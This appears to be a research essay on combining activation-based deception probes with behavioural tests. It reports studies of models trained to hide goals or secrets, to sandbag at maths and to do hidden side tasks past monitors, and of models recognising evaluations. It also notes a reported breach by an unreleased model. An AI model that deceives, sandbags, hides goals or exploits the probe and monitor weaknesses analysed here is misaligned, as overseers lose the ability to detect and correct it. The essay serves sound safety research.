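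The activations contain the information (right-hand column), but a probe trained on different lies may not detect it (left-hand column). An AUROC of 0.13 means that a lie scores *lower* than an honest answer 87% of the time. A high score from that probe would therefore be evidence of honesty, but nobody would know this without testing the probe on that kind of lie. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Cooney and colleagues found label noise in the harmful-question tests.

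### One deceptive response

Even a perfect lie detector would not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, because well-behaved models say false things too. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon and that a wrong one will stop him. A model that answers wrongly may have deceived him, but few developers would want to withdraw it for that. One model, Gemma 3, often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, which makes it doubtful that it was deceiving him.

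In another test, the model plays a secret service agent who tells the President that some documents are safe when they may not be. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were safe, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a novel. If it was writing fiction, it wasn't lying to the reader by writing a character who lies.

Suppose a misaligned model would lie in a proportion q₁ of its responses to a test, and an aligned model in a proportion q₀. If the probe has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f for single responses, one flagged response has this likelihood ratio as evidence of misalignment:

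[q₁s + (1 − q₁)f] / [q₀s + (1 − q₀)f]

With s at 95% and f at 1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 as evidence that the response is deceptive. If misaligned models lie in 20% of their responses and aligned models never lie, the flag's ratio as evidence that the model is misaligned is about 20. If aligned models lie in 10% of their responses because they are playing along with the scenario, that ratio is only 1.9, and a perfect probe would raise it only to 2. Using scenarios in which aligned models seldom lie would help far more than improving the probe.

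An audit also covers many responses, so the developer should count the flags instead of asking whether there were any. In 1,000 responses from an honest model, this probe would raise about 10 false alarms. A model that lied in 2% of its responses would produce about 29 flags. That difference is clear if the false-positive rate really is 1%, but if the rate is 3% in this setting, the honest model would produce about 30 flags.

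Nor does the absence of a detected lie show that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model need not lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Cooney and colleagues think researchers could probably train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it honestly. A probe for lies would not flag such a model's denial of the goal.

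Smith and colleagues would also want to know why a model said something false. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. The poker player's kind of deception worries safety researchers more, since a model that plans around what its overseers believe can also plan around their tests. A single flagged response can't distinguish the two kinds, so researchers have to vary what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

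### Models trained to deceive

Developers have no supply of confirmed deceptive models to test their methods on, so researchers train models to hide something. A method's sensitivity measured on these models may not apply to a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

The test models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might also have come to believe it is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs their answers were supposed to contradict. If they didn't hold those beliefs, a probe that failed to flag them as lying may have been working properly.

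Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models and checked their beliefs. One type had learned that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, so the belief affected its translation as well as its answers about gender. On similar tasks that were not in the training data, the better of the two base models used the learned gender 78% of the time.

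The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had simply received instructions to lie:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, another AI system that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

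The detectors' accuracy fell for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with instructions instead of training, the "did you lie?" probe did well again, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training seems to have caused its problem. The other two detectors in the table did badly even then, so they seem unable to handle this kind of secret at all.

Newer probes do better on such models. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs on seven models of the same type and on the Bird Labs model, and reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The worst result, 0.63, was for a model that had learned to underperform at maths. When they added an example of that behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The model may not have represented this habit internally until the conversation included an example.

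A real case could differ from all of these. Cooney and colleagues made their models by having an ordinary model follow a written description of the hidden behaviour, then training on the results, so the lies may resemble instructed ones. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors. The false-positive rates come from honest answers by models that have a secret, for example when the gender model says it doesn't know the user's age. They don't show how often the probe flags a model that has no secret, which a developer also needs to know.

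### What activations add to the text

A probe is most useful when a reader can't answer the question from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so the denial alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, a ratio of about 31. In the chain rule for joint evidence, this factor comes entirely from the activations.

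Reading the activations wasn't always necessary, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had told the truth and measured how likely it was to answer yes or no. Across the eight trained models, this simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A probe has less advantage over a good reader when a model's actions reveal what it is doing. In one set of tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed AI agents to do a normal job and a hidden side task. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, while the best AI monitor that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor built on another model, Kimi K3. These comparisons show which detector is better on its own,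 but a probe that flags exactly what the monitor flags, only more reliably, might add little to the monitor's result.

*AuditBench* comes closer to measuring added value, because the investigator keeps its ordinary chat and gains one tool at a time. With chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit with them, and made almost no difference on some others. One of these tools, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

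None of those tools was a deception probe, so this isn't a direct test of one, but it does show that information about activations can be hard to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or failed to turn what it saw into a guess. The success rates also can't give us likelihood ratios, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour. The investigator always makes ten guesses, so it would also attribute hidden behaviours to a model that had none.

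The text that models write may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations.

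OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by case review by a model, further automated investigation, and a human response. Cooney and colleagues think current lie detectors may be useful as one part of an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

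### How both methods can be wrong about the same model

The value of a second positive result depends on how often the behavioural test also flags models that the probe has wrongly flagged. Several features of how researchers build these methods could raise that rate.

Probes are often trained on labels based on behaviour. If an AI judge labels responses as deceptive or not, a probe trained on those labels will also learn the judge's mistakes. If the same judge then scores the behavioural test, the two methods may agree only because they share those mistakes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a probe trained on a monitor's labels. On one model, changing the prompt but keeping the same label moved the probe's score as much as changing the label did.

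Labels taken from a model's written reasoning cause a related problem. Smith and colleagues point out that these labels count as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. A probe trained on them may learn to detect only written deception, which a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch anyway.

A probe that seems to detect false answers may instead be detecting the prompt. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tried separated the true answers from the false ones quite well. But all the false answers and none of the true ones followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. To remove this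 difference, they then placed both answers after the role-play prompt.

They also tested whether probes confuse honesty with following instructions. In one example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The first is correct but ignores the instruction, and the second is wrong but obeys it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the role-play prompt | True answers disobey, false ones obey |
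|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these confusions. They expect that other confusions remain and may cause their probe to fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same general point, that a probe can be accurate without detecting the property it is named after.

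The results matter for agreement because a behavioural test often uses its prompt to put the model under pressure. If the probe is applied to the same conversation and responds to that prompt, it will tend to be positive in the cases where the scenario has pushed an innocent model into saying something false. A probe might also respond to the topic of a conversation, such as weapons or hacking. Moustafa and colleagues suspect something like this in the harmful-question tests, where lies are mixed with refusals and dangerous subject matter, but they did not test it separately.

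Role-play can make both methods wrong about a model even if each is right about its responses. In the first section, the probe and the behavioural test each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 8%. Suppose that 10% of innocent models treat strange scenarios as fiction and lie in character, and that each method independently flags 80% of these models and no other innocent ones. The false-positive rate of each method is still 8%, so the probe flags 784 of 9,800 innocent models. The behavioural test then flags about 627 of those 784, compared with 63 if the errors were independent. It also flags 80% of the deceptive models that the probe flagged, so its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of deception stays at 17%.

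A model may also recognise that it is being tested. MASK is a widely used honesty test that includes the secret agent scenario. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real users. Models don't always mention such suspicions. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a 2026 research digest, mentions unspoken awareness of testing in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* says the company has made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic to counter the problem.

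Recognition mainly weakens the evidence from two *negative* results. Suppose that 20% of deceptive models recognise the tests and behave honestly throughout, and that each method catches all the rest. A negative probe result lowers the probability of deception from 2% to 0.4%. A negative behavioural test then lowers the probability no further, because it misses the same models as the probe. If the two methods missed deceptive models independently, the probability would fall to 0.1%. Two positive results become slightly stronger evidence, with a joint ratio of 125 instead of 100, as with the two cancer tests that missed the same patients.

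Researchers have measured some of these effects separately. Von Klinski and colleagues measured how much prompts and instructions distort probe results, and Smith and colleagues measured how implausible the tests seem to models. But those experiments don't show how often a probe and a behavioural test both flag the same harmless model. A developer needs that rate, and to estimate it would have to run both methods on many models that it had good reason to think harmless.

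Meanwhile, they can look for a further test for which deception and role-play predict different results. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the characters that the MASK prompts had given it. If a flagged model corrects its false statement after being told the same, role-play becomes a more likely explanation. If it doesn't, it may be lying or may believe what it said. When a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to persuade it otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its beliefs.

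Developers can also run the probe on conversations from ordinary use and keep the staged scenarios for the behavioural test, much like drawing a separate tube of blood for each laboratory. A model that lies only because it treats a staged scenario as fiction would have little reason to lie while helping someone with a spreadsheet, so the probe would be less likely to produce the same error as the behavioural test.

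## Requiring both signals or weighing them: a worked trigger

Suppose a developer keeps its two methods apart like this and wants to commit in advance to withdrawing a model if the evidence of deception is strong enough. It has to choose a trigger. Under an agreement rule, it withdraws the model only if both methods are positive. Under a weighing rule, it withdraws the model if the combined likelihood ratio of all the results passes a threshold. The better rule depends on how the methods err and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so we compare the two using figures that are all illustrative.

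### Four possible results

As before, 2% of models like this one are deceptive. The probe flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. The behavioural test flags 30% of deceptive models and 1% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a ratio of 30. Because the behavioural test misses most deceptive models, a negative result is weak evidence that a model is innocent, with a ratio of 0.71 compared with 0.21 for a negative probe result.

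If the two methods' errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 models.

| Probe | Behavioural test | Deceptive models | Innocent models | Combined ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 480 | 49 | 480 | 91% |
| Positive | Negative | 1,120 | 4,851 | 11.3 | 19% |
| Negative | Positive | 120 | 931 | 6.3 | 11% |
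| Negative | Negative | 280 | 92,169 | 0.15 | 0.3% |

A positive behavioural test is stronger evidence of deception than a positive probe. Yet a model is less likely to be deceptive when only the behavioural test is positive than when only the probe is. The probe catches most deceptive models, so its negative result is stronger evidence against deception than a negative behavioural test.

### The cost of each mistake

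Two positives make deception very likely, but whether the developer should wait for both also depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Withdrawing a non-deceptive model (a false alarm) loses the developer revenue and deprives its customers of a useful tool. Leaving a deceptive model in use (a miss) could do much more damage. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, each compared with making the right decision.

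If the probability of deception is p, leaving the model in use costs p × M on average, and withdrawing it costs (1 − p) × F. Withdrawal is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Only two positives raise the probability above it, so the agreement rule is right. Over the 100,000 models, that rule produces 1,569 mistakes, of which 1,520 are misses and 49 are false alarms. Withdrawing a model after either positive would produce 6,111 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. Never withdrawing a model would produce 2,000.

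If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting falls to 10%. A positive result from either method is then enough, even if the other is negative, so the agreement rule ignores useful evidence. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9, the errors total 13,729 under the agreement rule and 8,351 under the either-signal rule. Most of that reduction comes from the probe, since acting on the probe alone would give a total of 8,500.

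The agreement rule raises few false alarms but misses most deceptive models. It detects 24% of them and flags 0.05% of innocent models, while the either-signal rule detects 86% and flags 5.95%. A developer tests far fewer than 100,000 models, but even with ten innocent models, the either-signal rule would have a 46% chance of triggering the withdrawal of at least one, compared with 0.5% for the agreement rule.

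Dividing the innocent models by the deceptive ones in each row of the table gives the point at which that result becomes worth acting on:

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 times as bad | Never withdraw |
| 0.1 to 4.3 times | Withdraw if both are positive |
| 4.3 to 7.8 times | Withdraw if the probe is positive |
| 7.8 to 329 times | Withdraw if either is positive |
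| More than 329 times | Always withdraw |

An agreement rule is sound when the threshold is above the probability after either single positive and at or below the probability after both. In this case, the threshold has to be between 19% and 91%. Even this wide range excludes any developer who thinks that missing a deceptive model is five times as bad as withdrawing an innocent one.

The right rule also depends on the prior. With a threshold of 50%, the agreement rule is right for priors between about 0.2% and 8%. If 10% of models were deceptive, a model with a positive probe and a negative behavioural test would have a 56% probability of being deceptive, and the developer should act. A commitment written for one generation of models could therefore be wrong for the next, even if the tests work just as well.

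### When innocent models set off both alarms

Separate conversations may not remove every shared error, because a harmless oddity in a model's training could still lead both methods to flag it. Suppose this raises the share of innocent models that both methods flag from 0.05% to 0.5%, while each method's own false-positive rate stays the same. Both methods then flag 480 deceptive models and 490 innocent ones, and the probability that a model flagged by both is deceptive falls from 91% to 49%.

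At a threshold of 50%, even agreement is now slightly too weak to justify withdrawal.

Meanwhile, a positive from only one method becomes stronger evidence. A positive from the probe alone now gives a probability of about 20%, and so does one from the behavioural test alone, up from 11%. Half of the behavioural test's false alarms now coincide with one from the probe, so a positive behavioural test is less likely to be a false alarm when the probe is negative. At a threshold of 10%, the developer should still act on either signal.

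If the two methods' false alarms overlap enough, agreement is weaker evidence of deception than disagreement. Suppose both methods flag 0.8% of innocent models. The probe is then positive in four out of five behavioural false alarms. It is also positive for four out of five deceptive models, so once the behavioural test is positive, the probe result makes no difference. If the overlap is any greater, a positive behavioural test is stronger evidence of deception when the probe is negative.

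### A negative test and a test nobody ran

Under an agreement rule, a negative behavioural test has the same effect as a missing one, because there aren't two positives in either case. But a test that nobody has run is no evidence either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

| Result so far | Other method negative | Other method not yet run |
|---|---|---|
| Positive probe | 19% | 25% |
| Positive behavioural test | 11% | 38% |

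The difference is small when only the probe has been run, because a negative behavioural test is weak evidence. When only the behavioural test has been run, a developer that recorded the missing probe result as negative would underestimate the probability by a factor of three.

A developer should run the missing test only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the behavioural test is positive, which puts the probability at 38%, and the threshold for withdrawing the model is 50%. The developer shouldn't withdraw the model yet, but it should run the probe, which has a one-in-three chance of being positive and raising the probability to 91%. If the threshold is 10%, the developer should withdraw the model whatever the probe's result, and waiting for that result only prolongs the risk.

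An agreement rule also gives a developer that doesn't want to act a reason to delay the second test. A commitment can prevent this by setting a deadline for the second test once the first is positive, and making withdrawal the default if the developer misses it.

### What a yes-or-no result leaves out

With a yes-or-no result, a probe score just above the cut-off has the same effect as a very high one. Suppose that 25% of deceptive models and 0.05% of innocent ones get a very high score, which gives that score a likelihood ratio of 500. Another 55% of deceptive models and 4.95% of innocent ones score above the cut-off but not very high, which gives a ratio of about 11. The earlier figure of 16 was an average over the two groups.

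| Probe score | Behavioural test | Share of deceptive models | Share of innocent models | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Positive | 7.5% | 0.0005% | 99.7% |
| Very high | Negative | 17.5% | 0.0495% | 88% |
| Ordinary positive | Positive | 16.5% | 0.0495% | 87% |
| Ordinary positive | Negative | 38.5% | 4.9% | 14% |

In the second row, the model is 88% likely to be deceptive even though the behavioural test was negative. The agreement rule would do nothing, because it requires a positive result from a test that misses 70% of deceptive models.

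The agreement rule fires in the first and third rows. If the developer instead acted on very high probe scores alone (the first and second rows), detection would rise from 24% to 25% and the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.05%.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that such a swap never reduces detection. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, for any limit on the false-alarm rate, no rule detects more true cases than one that acts on results in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until it reaches the limit. (If the next result would exceed the limit, the rule acts on it only some of the time, at random.) A result's likelihood ratio is the detection it adds per unit of false alarms. Any other rule that uses up the same limit must include some lower-ratio results in place of higher-ratio ones, and exchanging them at the same false-alarm rate cannot reduce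 detection.

If each method gives only a yes or no, two positives have the highest likelihood ratio of the four possible results. By the lemma, no rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% can then detect more true cases than requiring agreement. Another rule is better only if 0.05% is the wrong rate given the consequences of false alarms and misses, or if the methods also produce scores that the developer ignores.

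With a threshold of 50%, the developer should act in the first three rows. This raises detection from 24% to about 42%, while false alarms rise only from 0.05% to 0.1%. Results just below the cut-offs are also evidence. A probe score just below its cut-off might have a likelihood ratio of 3, and a behavioural result just short of positive a ratio of 4. Together they would raise the probability of deception from 2% to 20%, but a yes-or-no rule would count both as negative and put the probability at 0.3%.

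These gains depend on knowing the ratios. A ratio of 500 implies that very high scores occur in only one innocent model in 2,000, and no developer has enough models to check that directly. A cautious developer could cap the ratio for any single result at, say, 100. A very high probe score with a negative behavioural test would then give a probability of 59%, still above a 50% threshold for acting.

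### Two meanings of "both"

So far, "both" has meant two signals of one fact, that the model is deceptive. A commitment can also require two facts, each with its own evidence. For example, the developer might promise to withdraw a model if it is both deceptive and able to evade monitoring, believing that only the combination is dangerous.

The calculation is then like that for a civil claim with two elements. Suppose the probe and the behavioural test are both positive, so the model is 91% likely to be deceptive, and other tests indicate a 60% chance that the model can evade monitoring. If these facts are independent, the probability of both is 54%. Another positive test for deception, with a likelihood ratio of 30, would make deception almost certain but raise the combined probability only to just under 60%.

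When two signals concern the same fact, a very strong one can make up for a weak or negative one, as the very high probe score did, so requiring both signals may discard evidence. When there are two facts, the probability that both are true can't exceed the probability of the less likely one. Requiring both facts is a decision about which models count as dangerous.

A phrase such as "internal and behavioural evidence of deception" might refer to two ways of detecting the same tendency. Or its writers might want the probe to show that the model intends to deceive and the behavioural test to show that it acts on that intention, much as criminal courts usually require both a guilty mind and a guilty act. On that reading, a positive probe with a negative behavioural test may mean that the model has the intention but hasn't acted on it, and more evidence of the intention wouldn't show that it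 had.

Several requirements in current safety frameworks apply only when two separate facts both hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level at which misalignment risks may begin to arise. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of its own deployment) *and* enough stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). These are separate abilities, so evidence of one can't replace evidence of the other. The standard of proof is low, however, because the two abilities only have to be strong enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

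Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has another example in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, provided it is also plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Proof that the rate has doubled doesn't show why, so Anthropic needs evidence for both conditions. But the standards of proof differ, because the second condition only has to be plausible.

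### What developers have committed to

Under Anthropic's policy, a system crosses the threshold for high-stakes misalignment if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. No test has to show that the system is inclined to do so, and no rule in the policy makes action depend on having both internal and behavioural evidence of deception.

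Once a system crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that the system will not carry out such sabotage. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should include some combination of restricted access, monitoring, proof that the model lacks the ability, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. For its own models, it promises regular reports on their propensities and the overall risk. It also plans alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but gives no formula for combining those findings with behavioural evidence.

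Google DeepMind has no agreement rule for misalignment either. When a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, and may consider the model's propensities, its capabilities and the defences against it together. This is a form of weighing, but the company has not published how much each factor counts.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The trigger is a capability, not agreement between signs of deception. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September,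 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said in the same document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still working on a framework to codify this.

These companies increasingly ask for an argument that a model is safe. Requiring two negative results before keeping a model is a strict rule, whereas requiring two positives before withdrawing it is lenient. If the safety argument needs a negative result from both the probe and the behavioural test, a positive result from either one defeats it. The developer is then in effect using the either-signal rule, with 86% detection and 5.95% false alarms.

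Two negative results can also mislead if deceptive models recognise both tests. This problem applies to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concludes from four lines of argument that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with adversarial training and an examination of how the company trained these models each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

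Four moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that we start from even odds, and that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Combining all four arguments would bring the probability down to about 2%. If they all had the same weakness, it might stay near 20%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

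### Reasons to insist on agreement anyway

A developer that doesn't know its methods' error rates has some reason to prefer an agreement rule. Suppose the probe's false-positive rate in a real audit is 20% instead of 5%. A positive probe with a negative behavioural test would then give a probability of only 5%, well below even the 10% threshold, and the either-signal rule would flag about 21% of innocent models. Two positives would still give a probability of 71%.

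But this protection depends on the errors being independent. An agreement rule still depends on an error rate, because two positives justify action at a threshold of 50% only if fewer than 0.49% of innocent models are flagged by both methods. To support that with 95% confidence, the developer would need to run both methods on about 610 models it knew to be innocent and find none that both flagged.

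The rule also can't detect more deceptive models than its weaker method does. If the behavioural test actually detects only 10% of them, the agreement rule detects 8%.

A weighing rule can allow for unknown rates directly. If the probe's false-positive rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, the developer should use the average, 12.5%, which gives a positive result a ratio of 6.4. Averaging the two ratios, 16 and 4, would wrongly give 10. With a ratio of 6.4 and a negative behavioural test, the probability is 8%, so a developer with a 10% threshold would no longer act on the probe alone.

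Simplicity is another reason. Outsiders can easily check whether two tests were positive, while a formula full of estimated probabilities is harder to explain and to audit. However, a weighing rule can be almost as simple. If we measure weight in decibans, as Turing and Good did, the whole calculation fits on a score card:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting point (prior of 2%) | −17 |
| Very high probe score | +27 |
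| Ordinary positive probe | +10 |
| Negative probe | −7 |
| Positive behavioural test | +15 |
| Negative behavioural test | −2 |
| Either method not run | 0 |

The developer adds up the points and acts if the total is above 0 (for a threshold of 50%) or above −9.5 (for 10%). Despite the rounding, this gives the right decision for every combination in the table. The card is right only if the two methods' errors are independent.

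The remaining defence of a bright line is that a company with money at stake may find reasons not to act, and a fixed rule makes this harder. The current frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The critical review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

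A recent decision shows how open such criteria can be. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed a model in November to develop stronger protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. This criterion allows for caution, but nobody outside the company could say beforehand what would count as satisfactory.

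This is a good argument for fixing a rule in advance, but not for choosing the agreement rule. An agreement rule is in one respect easier to defeat, because a developer that wants to avoid acting needs to weaken only one of the two tests. If the developer makes the behavioural scenarios so mild that they detect 10% of deceptive models instead of 30%, detection under the agreement rule falls from 24% to 8%. Under the either-signal rule, it falls only from 86% to 82%.

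A weighing rule has a different weakness, which is that someone who dislikes the result can argue afterwards for a lower prior. Lowering the prior from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the probability after two positives from 91% to 49%. The developer should therefore publish the prior, the ratios and the threshold before testing begins, preferably after people with no stake in the release have reviewed them.

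Anthropic has found that lists of required safeguards for future models are too rigid. In 2024, it stopped using prespecified evaluations to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Any published score card would have the same problem, since a probe's ratio of 16 comes from existing models and the next model might represent deception differently.

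A developer can keep a fixed rule without relying too heavily on it by setting a separate threshold for each action. Google DeepMind does something like this for capabilities. If a model reaches an "alert threshold", set somewhat below a critical level, the company investigates how close the model is to that level and prepares a response, which need not involve the full set of safeguards. For signs of deception, a developer could restrict a model's access and monitor it more closely after a positive from either method, since doing this to a model that isn't deceptive does relatively little harm. It could withdraw the model only after two positives or a very high probe score. It could also have outside reviewers update the ratios before it tests each new model.
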